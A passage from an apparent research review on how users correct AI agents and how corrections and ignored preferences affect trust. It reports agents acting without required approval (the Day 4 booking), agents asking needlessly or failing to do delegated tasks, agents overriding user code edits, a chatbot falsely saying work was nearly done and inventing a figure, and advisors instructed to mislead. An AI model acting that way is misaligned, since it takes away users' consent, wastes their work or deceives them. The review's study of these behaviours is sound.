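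The experiment can't show whether the one-page file made agents less likely to try, because an error in Dhuri's script put the gate in front of the service in every run with that file and every run with no file. The seven crossings came from runs with a neutral file of the same length. The gate's reliability doesn't depend on these small numbers, because it stops any matching action routed through it, as a permission rule does.

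This makes a gate suitable for prohibitions. The debug-file correction requires the agent to do something, and blocking other actions won't make it do that. A program could keep the job open while certain files remain, but someone has to specify which ones. A pattern that matches names ending in ".tmp" would miss a debug script called "test2.py", and a broader pattern might include a file the developer wants to keep. So an outside rule can enforce a narrow version of her correction, but the rest depends on the agent's judgement.

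### Training the model on users' replies

All these methods leave the weights unchanged. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, instead train a model on what users write after its responses. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers yes and adds a few words of explanation, and the user complains that she wanted one word. The method goes back to the original response and has the same model calculate how likely each word would have been if it had already seen the complaint. The training signal for each word is

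*A* = log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the word's original probability and *p*₁ its probability in the light of the complaint. If an unwanted word falls from 0.60 to 0.15 (invented figures), *A* is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. Words that become more probable get a positive signal. Nobody has to label the conversation or write a better answer.

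Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 conversations between real users and older OpenAI chatbots. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general response quality. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on the second test but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding questions. These gains are modest. They also come from chat, so they don't show that an agent would get better at tasks such as tidying a folder.

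The model's developer does the work, and users contribute simply by replying. But as with ratings, no individual user can count on her complaint having any effect. The researchers also adapted models to individual users, though these users were simulated. Some real replies only reflect a change of mind, and training on them could penalize an agent that had done nothing wrong.

The table compares the routes by who has to do the work and what the user gets for it.

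| Route | Who does the work | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | Software extracts and retrieves them | Nothing, since retrieval may miss the note and the agent may ignore it |
| Instruction file | The user writes and maintains it | The agent normally receives the text |
| Learned rules with checks | Software learns the rules and checks the work | A limited number of attempts to fix violations that a check detects |
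| Rules that require proof | The user reviews rules and evidence, and the agent supplies the evidence | A strict step stays open until the agent submits evidence |
| Permission rule or gate | The user or an administrator defines what to block | Matching actions don't go through |
| Training on replies | The model's developer | Nothing about any single rule |

### When the user edits the work directly

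Users also correct agents by editing the project themselves, without writing a message. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found user edits to the project in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions, and tested what agents do when someone changes the code during a job. In 200 tasks where an agent had to repair a known fault, the researchers waited until it reached the relevant code, then inserted an edit averaging seven lines, with a message saying that the user had made it. If the agent returned to that code, they tried again up to twice.

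The edits were deliberately wrong but plausible. Each conflicted with the repair, and the researchers confirmed that the program would still fail its tests if the correct fix were added on top. Across nine models, the average share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 points, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In 63.3% of the failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved alone, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end.

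When Tan and colleagues inserted small edits that fitted the task, seven models solved almost exactly as many tasks as before (−0.1 points), but conflicting edits lowered their scores by 7.2 points, so interruption alone doesn't explain the loss. Lack of notice doesn't fully explain it either. In a smaller test with four models, silent edits lowered every model's score, and adding a message about the edit lowered three of the scores slightly further. Some agents may have missed what the edit did, and others may have seen the conflict and deferred to the user. The final code often doesn't show which happened.

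SWE-Touch is a stress test in which an agent has to override the user's edit to pass. Typical corrections should be kept: a developer who changes a button from grey to green generally wants it to stay green. GPT 5.5 lost the least and acted against the final edit in 90% of a sample of runs. That was right in these tasks, but it would be maddening if the agent did the same to a sound correction. The results for harmless edits don't show whether it would, because SWE-Touch scored whether the program passed its tests, not whether the user's change survived. It also didn't test whether an agent that kept an edit would learn a preference from it and apply that preference to the next file.

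## How ignored preferences lower trust, and how far it recovers

The agent that sorted the household papers got the years right but ignored its user's rule about deletion. Oh and colleagues tested how this kind of behaviour affects trust by asking 30 people to read histories of agents at work. Every result in the histories was correct, but trust still fell when the agent ignored the user's wishes.

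The researchers study proactive agents, which look for useful work without waiting for a request and so must constantly decide when to ask the user first. In one of their written histories, the user takes a language class after work and keeps putting off revision. An agent connected to the class app and the user's calendar can book 15-minute review sessions, each with a phone reminder ten minutes before. On Day 1, the user tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a session or reminder.

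On Day 2, the class app posts a unit on ordering in a café. The agent proposes a session for the next evening at 20:00, says that it hasn't changed anything yet, and adds the session once the user agrees. On Day 3, the user repeats the rule. On Day 4, the app posts a unit on asking for directions. This time the agent adds a session and a reminder straight away, then reports what it has done. The agent's only fault is that it didn't ask, since the session covers the right phrases and clashes with nothing, and the user can delete it at any time.

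Participants read four histories, each covering a simulated week. In one, the agent followed the user's preference throughout. In another, it kept acting without the required approval. In a third, it kept asking even though the user had told it to go ahead. The fourth mixed good and bad behaviour. At Days 2, 4 and 7, participants imagined themselves as the user and rated their trust from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). They also rated how appropriate the agent's latest decision to ask or act had been.

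### How far trust fell and came back

The table gives the average change in trust from one rating to the next.

| What the agent did | Change in trust (points) |
|---|---|
| Followed the preference both times | +0.17 |
| Followed it, then ignored it | −1.86 |
| Ignored it, then followed it | +1.27 |
| Ignored it both times | −0.44 |

Some participants saw the agent follow the preference, ignore it and then follow it again. Their average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. They rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness, so their lower trust wasn't a reaction to that action. Thirty whole-number ratings can't average 4.71, so these figures probably come from a smaller group, perhaps as few as seven people.

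Oh and colleagues conclude that trust can be easier to lose than to rebuild. The difference between a fall of 1.86 points and a rise of 1.27 is weak evidence for this, because part of it may come from the 1-to-5 scale. Someone who starts at 4.43 can fall by at most 3.43 points, so a fall of 1.86 covers 54% of the available distance. She is then at 2.57 and can rise by at most 2.43, so a rise of 1.27 covers 52%. The group that ended at 3.43 is better evidence, because the scale didn't prevent them from returning to 4.43.

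Even so, a perfectly reasonable user wouldn't have gone all the way back either. Suppose she estimates the chance that the agent will ask next time with Laplace's rule, a standard formula for judging from a short record:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of occasions she has seen and *k* is the number on which the agent asked. After Day 2 her estimate is 2/3. It falls to 1/2 after the violation and recovers to 3/5 when the agent asks again. She needs to see it ask once more before she is back at 2/3. With a longer record, the violation lowers her estimate less but the way back takes longer. If the agent had asked nine times before its first violation, it would have to ask ten more times to restore her estimate. The histories stop after a single return to good behaviour, so they can't show whether trust stays damaged or just takes a while to return. One participant expected it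 to take a long time.

The order of events may also affect trust, but earlier findings conflict on how. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, describe one experiment in which a robot lost more trust by failing at the end of a task than by failing earlier, and another in which severe errors did more damage at the start. In their own study, 364 people watched an AI system classify 14 images with at most one mistake. They conclude that trust depends on the timing and severity of errors as well as on accuracy. They also warn that a designer could make people trust a system more than its record justifies by arranging for a session to end well. In the histories that Oh's team wrote, ending well restored only some of the lost trust.

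The study has other limits. The participants were 24 students and six working people. All of them used language models at least four days a week, and 26 had used agents before. They judged somebody else's week on paper and lost nothing themselves. The survey also drew attention to the violation by repeating the user's rule, reminding participants of their earlier rating and asking whether the agent had been right to act without checking. A busy user might have missed the Day 4 booking or been glad of it, while someone who had typed the same rule twice might have been angrier than the participants were. The direction of the changes is probably right, but their exact sizes shouldn't be applied to real use.

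### Choosing between permission and quality

Participants also chose between pairs of agents. When both agents did equally good work but only one respected the user's wishes about asking, participants chose that one 88.3% of the time and rated its behaviour 2.16 points more appropriate on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 2.62). When the agents differed in whether their work was correct, participants chose the correct one 92.2% of the time and rated it 2.44 points higher (2.04 to 2.82).

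The two sets of comparisons used different scenarios, and some had an easy answer. In one, an agent recommended a monitor that the shopper's laptop couldn't connect to. These figures therefore don't establish that permission matters almost as much as correctness.

Other pairs made participants choose between complete work and asking for approval. In one, the user wants a review session with notes on three phrases and their meanings, and wants to confirm it before the agent adds it. Agent A adds the session with complete notes without asking, while Agent B asks first but leaves out one meaning. In 68.3% of comparisons where the user had required approval, participants preferred the agent that asked, even though its work was less complete.

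The result was very different when the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. Participants chose between an agent that went ahead but did slightly incomplete work and one that did complete work but asked anyway. Only 15.0% of choices went to the agent that followed the user's preference. People seem more willing to forgive an agent for asking needlessly than for acting without approval. That is reasonable, since a question takes only a moment to answer, while an unapproved action takes away the user's chance to refuse. The flaws in the work were minor, though, and participants might well have given up the right to be asked if Agent B had booked the wrong evening.

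Needless questions can still lower trust. In one history, the user had told the agent not to seek approval, and a participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". The woman who told her agent to ask before deleting presumably wouldn't want it to ask before creating each folder as well, even though doing so wouldn't break her rule.

People also cared about when an agent did its work. They accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time if it competed with something they were already doing, for example by using up the AI allowance they needed for a job application due that evening. They accepted overnight work 97.8% of the time, even if it needed correcting in the morning. These questions measured willingness to accept help, not trust, but people again turned down correct work because of how the agent did it.

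### Competence, respect and predictability

The Day 4 booking could lower trust for at least three reasons. The user may doubt the agent's competence, because it apparently couldn't remember a simple instruction. She may think it remembered the instruction but gave her wishes little weight. Or she may no longer know what it will do next time. What would restore her trust depends on which doubt she has. Better work might reassure someone who doubts the agent's competence, but it would do little for a user whose sessions were already in the right place.

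One overall rating can't separate these doubts, but the results offer some clues. Poor work can't explain the fall in trust, because none of the work was poor. Unpredictability probably isn't the whole explanation either, because an agent that breaks the same rule every time is fairly predictable, yet trust fell by a further 0.44 points when participants saw a second violation in a row. One participant saw no great harm in the outcome but trusted the agent less because it had departed from the request, which sounds like a doubt about respect. Another, reading about an agent that had gone back to asking, doubted its predictability, writing that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior". Both doubts seem to contribute, but how much each does is a guess.

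Participants also seem to have judged the agent by the user's wishes rather than their own. Before the survey, they had said how they would want such tasks handled. They chose the agent that respected the user's preference 85.7% of the time when it matched their own and 90.6% of the time when it didn't.

People do not always take disobedience as disrespect. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, found that people trusted an agent more when it refused an order for a good reason. They asked volunteers at two US Navy centres to read about two warehouse robots that behaved identically until the last command, which was to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One robot obeyed, while the other apologised, said that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations, and left the pallet alone.

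On a scale from 0 to 5, the 55 people in the analysis gave the robot that refused an average of 3.75 for trustworthiness and the obedient one 2.84. The robot that refused also scored higher on three longer questionnaires. On one of them, its lead was largest in competence (1.10 points) and almost zero in reliability (0.15). Participants did, however, rate it slightly less predictable than the obedient robot. That difference was small relative to the variation in their answers, but the researchers had found a similar one in an earlier study.

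The two studies can both be right if people care more about whether an agent serves the user's purpose than about literal obedience. The human operator presumably didn't want to block an exit, and the robot explained its refusal while the operator could still decide what to do. The scheduling agent overrode a wish the user had stated twice, only to save her a question, and told her afterwards. This explanation is an inference from two very different scenarios, and neither study tested it.

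The warehouse study also has no trust rating from before the last command, so some of the difference may come from people losing trust in the robot that blocked the exit rather than gaining trust in the one that refused. The refusal was also clearly correct, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn suspect that a robot that sometimes refused for no good reason could end up less trusted than one that always obeyed. Although people trusted one robot more, they wanted a good way to monitor it about as much as they did for the other.

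### What model judges rated highly

Oh and colleagues also had language models rate trust, in a simulated test called Proactivity-Gym. Each of its ten scenarios covers seven to ten simulated days and comes in three versions, with users who delegate different amounts to the agent. In a shopping scenario, one user wants to approve everything from saving a purchase plan onwards, another lets the agent save the plan but not buy anything, and a third also lets it place a specified £160 order. For each task, the researchers decided in advance on the right intervention depth, or how far the agent should go unasked, and then checked whether the agent matched it.

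Claude Opus 5 matched the preferred intervention depth in 52.4% of tasks, averaged over two harnesses. The other models ranged from 39% to 51%. The main tests ran with reasoning switched off, but turning it on did little to improve the match. With more reasoning, GPT 5.6 Sol's work-quality score rose from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, while its match with the user's preferred depth stayed between 51.2% and 53.9%. Improving an agent's work therefore doesn't necessarily make it better at choosing when to ask.

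Two other models read the interactions and rated trust from the user's point of view. They gave Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, including 4.72 for how understandable it was and 4.60 for technical competence. Across all the runs, their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the work, but at only 0.23 with the match to the user's preferred depth. Oh et al. conclude that model judges are more tolerant of mismatches than people are.

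The judges and the participants rated different things. The participants read histories in which the work was always correct and only the asking went wrong. The judges read simulated runs in which both varied, so the quality of the work naturally influenced their ratings. They also rated five qualities (understandability, competence, reliability, attachment to the agent and faith in its future performance), none of which directly concerns whether the agent respected the user's wishes. A fairer test would have the same judge models rate the language-class history.

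The agents also often did too little in tasks that the user had delegated. Averaged over all models, 77.21% of these tasks ended without a valid attempt to carry out the action, and for Opus 5 the figure was 45.96%. Opus 5's match was 52.4%, but in many of the mismatched tasks it apparently asked when it didn't need to or failed to do the job at all, rather than acting without permission. People forgave excess caution fairly readily when they chose between agents, so they might have judged these runs less harshly than the Day 4 booking.

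The judges were somewhat sensitive to the difference. When Opus 5 moved from Claude Code to another harness, OpenClaw, its work score rose from 62.7 to 67.4, but its match with users' preferences fell from 54.3% to 50.5%, and the judges' trust rating fell from 4.35 to 4.15. Still, anyone who picks an agent by such ratings could easily end up with one that does good work but often misjudges when to ask.

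### When people keep following bad advice

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argued that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when avoiding them is a mistake. The fall in trust after one unapproved booking looks similar, although the scheduling agent's only error was not asking first. Later work found the reverse in some circumstances. Logg and colleagues (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", in which people rely too much on a machine's advice. Freel and colleagues mention an experiment in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

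*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct challenge. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. The advisor was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong answer in others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Depending on the experiment and the group, participants either learned the correct answer after each conversation or never did.

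The table shows how often people adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question. The fourth experiment isn't included because it had no advisor that was always wrong.

| Experiment | Did people learn the correct answers? | Advisor right four times | Advisor wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2, on a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
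| 3, on a question they were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, on a question they were confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

A bad record reduced the advisor's influence considerably when people learned the correct answers, but made no reliable difference when they didn't (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). Even without feedback, participants were more likely to resist the advisor during the first four questions if it was arguing for a wrong answer. But this didn't make them more doubtful of it on the next question.

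These experiments disagree with the scheduling study less than they seem to. One likely difference is whether the person can tell that something has gone wrong. Someone unsure about a physics problem needs an answer key to catch a bad advisor, but the language student can compare what the agent did with the rule she made herself. An ignored preference may therefore lower trust faster than a more harmful factual error. This is an inference, and it holds only if she finds out. The agent reported its Day 4 booking honestly. If it had said nothing or claimed her approval, she would have been in much the same position as the people who never saw the correct answers.

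Another difference is that Oh's team asked people how much they trusted an agent, while Jones and colleagues mainly recorded whether people took its advice. When Jones and colleagues did both, people's ratings did not always match their behavior. In the first experiment, people who had seen the advisor fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its advice on the next question. Their average confidence in their own answer to that question was 21%, so the advisor may still have seemed more reliable than they were. In the second experiment, people who got no feedback guessed that the bad advisor had been wrong more often than the good one, but followed it just as readily.

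The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones, and all participants received feedback. On the first question where participants and their advisor disagreed, they adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors is not earned gradually but starts high and is lost after visible failures. This pattern fits the scheduling study, where trust was already high at the first rating and barely rose when the agent kept behaving well.

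People in the first experiment were also bad at working out why the advisor had failed. Someone had instructed it to mislead them, but after four wrong answers they thought honest mistakes were about as likely an explanation (5.7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for deliberate misleading, on a seven-point scale). A user whose agent skips a confirmation probably can't tell any better whether it lost the instruction or prioritized something else, so she may be guessing about which kind of doubt to have.

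The experiments have their own weaknesses. Most participants were undergraduates, they weren't paid for correct answers, and each had five short conversations in one sitting. People might watch an advisor more carefully if bad advice could cost them money.

### Using what one doesn't trust

Field evidence shows even more clearly that use can continue without trust. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots every day. One of them, a business owner the researchers call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she kept using the chatbot. Another participant lost patience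 with a chatbot that had invented a figure while giving him investment advice. He said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," but he kept using it too.

Beacock and colleagues attribute this to perceived agency, a person's sense that she can shape her own life. Rhonda felt that chatbots had helped her to leave a religious cult and fulfil more of her potential, and one ruined evening didn't outweigh that. On this account, people decide whether to keep using a tool based on what it does for them rather than whether it deserves their trust. The researchers think that the usual models of trust, in which people use a tool more when it performs well and less when it makes errors, may no longer explain how people behave with chatbots.

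The interviews don't support a claim this strong. The researchers recruited heavy chatbot users, so they probably missed people who had given up after a bad failure. Participants also reported their own gains, some of which may be illusory, as the researchers acknowledge. The study ran from April to July 2025, before agents were widespread. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded it.

The interviews still suggest that people don't always stop using an agent when their trust in it falls. Participants in the scheduling study lost nothing by giving an agent a low rating, and when they chose between two agents, they could pick an equally good one that did ask. Rhonda was comparing her chatbot with having no help at all. That difference could explain much of the conflict between the studies, though neither tested it. Another interview is consistent with this explanation. Teddy, a salesman, usually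 used ChatGPT, but when it got stuck on a job he switched to DeepSeek, which solved the problem at once.

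## How giving feedback changes the user's own trust

When the woman with the household papers told her agent to ask before deleting anything, her complaint may have changed her own view of the agent as well as its next actions. Going through the lost files could make her remember the failure more clearly. She might also feel safer because the agent now has a rule she made. Either could happen whether or not the agent follows the rule.

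To study how giving feedback affects trust, researchers have to separate its effect from that of any improvement that follows, so several have used systems that only appear to learn. The systems found faces in photographs, sorted text, predicted exam results or filled a social media feed. In one study people helped to build an agent, but it only answered questions. None of the participants corrected an agent that was editing files or booking travel, so applying the findings to such agents is an inference.

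### Fixing errors that anyone can see

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, expected feedback to raise trust if the system then improved and to lower it otherwise. Studies of human teams had similarly found that people trusted a leader more if the leader considered their input and less if the leader ignored it.

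Researchers showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around what a computer had supposedly identified as human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and deliberately made mistakes in 18 of the pictures. All participants marked each picture as right or wrong. Some also had to fix the mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause for "updating" made the story more believable.

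People who fixed the mistakes trusted the system less than people who only marked them, and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. This was true whether accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

The researchers' explanation doesn't depend on whether the system learned. People spent longer on pictures the system got wrong than on those it got right, so they may have remembered the mistakes more easily. Drawing boxes is also a nuisance, which could lower the ratings by itself. Both groups had to spot the errors, so noticing them can't be the whole explanation. The people who fixed errors had also heard that the system was learning, and may have been disappointed when it kept making the same kinds of mistake.

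Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tried to separate the two. In the first of three experiments, 107 people did the same face task, with accuracy held at 80%. Some fixed errors and others only marked them. Within each group, the team told some participants that the system would learn and others that their answers would go to researchers. Two of the four resulting groups reused data from the 2020 study, so this experiment extends the earlier one but isn't an independent replication.

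What people heard about learning made no detectable difference. People who fixed errors were more inclined to think the system had got worse over the session, but their trust wasn't reliably lower, and the difference in estimated accuracy fell just short of statistical significance. According to the abstract, though, feedback lowered both trust and estimated accuracy. The 2020 results support that claim, but the new experiment supports it only weakly.

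The finding about learning is also uncertain because participants may not have fully believed that the system would learn. Those who were told it would gave an average of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly. A user who firmly expects an agent to remember her rule could react more strongly when it doesn't.

### Feedback on a matter of opinion

The other two experiments used a simple program that sorted textbook extracts into history and computer science and highlighted the five words that had most influenced each choice. The researchers had sabotaged it slightly, so that "hardware", for example, counted towards history. It was right 80% of the time in every round. One group of participants gave no feedback, a second corrected the subject and rated the highlighted words, and a third also chose five words of their own. The researchers told everyone who gave feedback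 that the program would learn from it, but it didn't.

The table compares all four experiments. "No difference" means no statistically reliable difference between people who gave different amounts of feedback.

| Experiment | People | Trust | Estimated accuracy | How accuracy seemed to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower among those who fixed errors | Lower among those who fixed errors | Roughly as it really did |
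| Faces, 2026 | 107 | No difference | No difference | Fell, though it was constant |
| Text, same order for everyone | 144 | No difference | No difference | Rose, though it was constant |
| Text, order varied | 94 | No difference | No difference | Rose, though it was constant |

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effect on trust depends on the kind of feedback. A picture either contains a face in a given place or it doesn't, so a user who gives feedback on face detection is correcting the system's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history book, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system to match the user's own judgment.

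The experiments didn't test this directly. The text program also explained its choices, which the face detector did not, and finding no difference between groups of this size doesn't prove that feedback had no effect. The subject of an extract was also a matter of fact, yet people who corrected it trusted the program no less than people who gave no feedback. One possible reason is that correcting the text program took less effort. With only two subjects to choose from, correcting a wrong answer takes no more work than marking it wrong, whereas users have to find a missed face and draw a box around it.

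In the text experiments, even people who had given no feedback thought the program had improved. A user can therefore feel that a system is getting better when it has learned nothing and she has given it no feedback.

### Being allowed to adjust a prediction

People may value being able to correct a system even before they have corrected anything. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) looked for a way to counter what they had found a year earlier, that people abandoned algorithms after seeing them err. They asked 288 people to predict 20 school students' rankings on a maths test, from 1 to 100, with a bonus for accuracy. Most participants had to choose between their own predictions and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average.

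Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and to 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20. In a second experiment with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
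| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

A two-point adjustment can only slightly reduce an average error of 17.5. People seem to have wanted some control over the result, even if it was too little to correct a bad prediction. This was also true when the advice came from a person. The option to adjust another participant's predictions by up to five points raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%.

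In both of the main experiments, people chose before they had used the model, so the results show the appeal of being offered control. A third experiment, with 818 people, came closer to measuring the effect of using it. Participants first made ten predictions. Some had to accept the model's figures, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust were more satisfied with the process, though not reliably more confident in it. All participants then learned how far off the predictions had been and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust, 30% now chose the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had not. Part of that difference may have arisen because people who had only accepted the model's figures had not seen how badly their own predictions would have done.

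Greater reliance on the model helped in this task. In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 points on average, while those who adjusted the model's estimates by up to 10 points were off by 17.9. But the same effect could do harm if a minor setting makes a user comfortable leaving an agent unchecked even though it often breaks her rules.

### Controls that do nothing

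Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found in *The Illusion of Control* that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. A slider presented as a popularity filter, which actually shuffled the posts, raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the feed didn't match what users had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

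A team that included Vaccaro later found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Each person had a working popularity slider, a slider that shuffled the posts, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users also found little difference.

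Hsu and colleagues think the original slider may have been useful after all. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones, even if they were random. In the later study, people could get new posts by scrolling.

Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Those who used the fake one were slightly more likely to feel in control (an estimated 12% against 8%), and people who felt in control tended to be more satisfied. Just having a slider on the screen, or clicking the nearly useless button, didn't noticeably raise satisfaction. The researchers therefore favour the explanation that people who expect a control to work use it and then see the results more positively. This is tentative, because participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

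The replication casts doubt on whether a control that does nothing reassures people much. It doesn't undermine the forecasting results, because the adjustments in those experiments did change the predictions, if only slightly, and participants had money at stake. Both feed studies also measured satisfaction, which isn't the same as trust, since someone can enjoy a feed without believing that it follows her instructions.

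### Helping to build an agent

Users contribute to agents in a more personal way, because they describe themselves and then correct the result. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would answer questions about household energy as those people would. The agents gave opinions but didn't control anyone's heating or choose a tariff.

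Many people have little time for decisions like choosing an energy tariff. One participant said, "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs," and would happily have let an AI system find the best one. Although the subject didn't much interest them, participants wanted to start with an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence once it had earned their trust.

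Each participant filled in a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned the answers into a description. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and answered three energy questions, then saw how their agent answered them. If the two answers differed too much, the participant's reasons went into the description and the agent tried again. Afterwards, participants and agents separately answered questions about five new situations.

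In the final survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. On the new questions, however, some agents took the same side as their person every time, and others almost never did. The agents' answers were also more alike than the people's and expressed stronger opinions, and the agents never chose the neutral option.

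The mismatches were clearest on a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car in a hurry. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents relied on general values and the needs of the grid.

An agent could follow a correction and still get the user's view wrong later. One participant opposed special energy tariffs for people struggling with their bills and preferred other kinds of help. After the interviewer added this view, the agent opposed a related proposal in the final survey, but the participant was now neutral.

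Fell argues that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine". The interview continued until most people had seen a good match, but it didn't show them how the agent would perform on other subjects. People also tend to find general descriptions accurate when they believe the descriptions were written specifically for them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. They may also be fond of something they helped to make, or prefer an answer that makes them sound considerate.

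Some agreement came from people shifting their views closer to their agents'. One participant had opposed automatic control of appliances, but decided after reading the agent's answer that they really objected to control by outsiders. This may have usefully clarified the participant's view, but it also means that a person and an agent can come to agree without the agent learning anything.

There is little evidence that taking part caused the overtrust. Fell had no comparison group with ready-made agents, and nearly everyone liked the first draft of their description before they had changed it. Participants never saw how their agents did on the new questions, so their ratings were reasonable given what they had seen in the interview. People also answer the same question differently at different times, especially on unfamiliar subjects, and Fell acknowledges that this probably explains some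 of the mismatches. Asking participants the same questions twice would have shown how many.

### When feedback lowers trust and when it raises it

These results suggest that giving feedback can affect trust in two opposite ways. Correcting a system draws attention to its errors, while contributing to it gives people a sense of control. The first effect seems more likely when the error is obvious, fixing it takes work and the user has to fix it, as with the faces. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people didn't know which predictions were wrong when they adjusted them, and they could leave any prediction alone. The interviews about energy also invited people to express a view, and usually ended with a success.

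The findings may conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Honeycutt's team asked people to rate a system they had to use, whereas Dietvorst's team mostly had people choose between a model and their own judgement. Someone could rate an agent lower after an hour of fixing its mistakes and still prefer it to one they can't correct. Dietvorst's third experiment recorded both ratings and choices, but its participants weren't fixing obvious errors, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

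If the effects carry over to agents, the number of corrections in a session is a poor guide to how they affect trust. A developer who tells an agent for the third time to remove its debug files is correcting a failure, while one who sends three messages about the shade of a button is getting the design she wants and may end up liking the agent more. The woman with the household papers has reason to feel both ways, because she had to recover a lease from the bin but also gave the agent a new instruction.

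### Telling real influence from apparent influence

People readily assume that their feedback worked if the system's performance improves afterwards. In the 2020 face experiment, the system used nobody's input, yet participants who saw its accuracy rise were more likely to agree that it had used their input correctly than participants who saw it stay level. To know whether a correction made a difference, a user needs to know what the agent would have done without it.

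One good result is weak evidence. In the test by Zhou's team, agents followed 31.6% of a user's preferences without any rules and 55.0% with them. Suppose those rates applied to the woman's rule about deletion, and that each job were independent. Then *k* successes in a row would be

(0.550 / 0.316)^*k*

times as likely if the agent had her rule as if it didn't. That is about 1.7 for one success and 5.3 for three. A failure doesn't settle the question either, since it would be about two thirds as likely with the rule as without it.

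She would learn more by running the agent several times on copies of the same folder, with and without the rule, and checking whether it asks more often with the rule. The folder should differ from the one that prompted her complaint, because Fell's agents often did well on the questions people had helped them with and then failed on new ones. Few users would go to this trouble for every preference, but a developer could run such tests and show users the results.

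An agent meant to represent someone's opinions needs a further check. The user could write down her own answers to some new questions, then read her agent's answers mixed with those of an agent built for somebody else. If she can't tell which agent is hers, its answers probably depend little on what she told it. Fell didn't try this, but it would help distinguish a good likeness from the Barnum effect. A notice that the agent has saved her preference is much weaker evidence, since the agent may not follow the preference it saved.

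## Approving, interrupting and leaving the agent to run

A user who can't tell whether her agent will follow a saved rule has to decide how closely to watch its next task. She can approve each action in advance, let the agent run and stop it if something looks wrong, or read the result afterwards. These are all forms of oversight, meaning a person's ability to notice, correct and stop what an agent does.

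To oversee an agent, a user has to see what it is doing, understand what the action will do, judge whether she wants it, and be able to correct or stop the agent in time. Suppose a user's agent asks to run a command that deletes eleven files from her household papers. The prompt lets her see the request, but she can understand it only if the prompt names the files and says whether she could recover them. To judge it, she has to know which of two nearly identical leases is the signed one. If she decides to refuse, she has to do so before the command runs. A failure at any of these steps can cause her to lose the signed lease.

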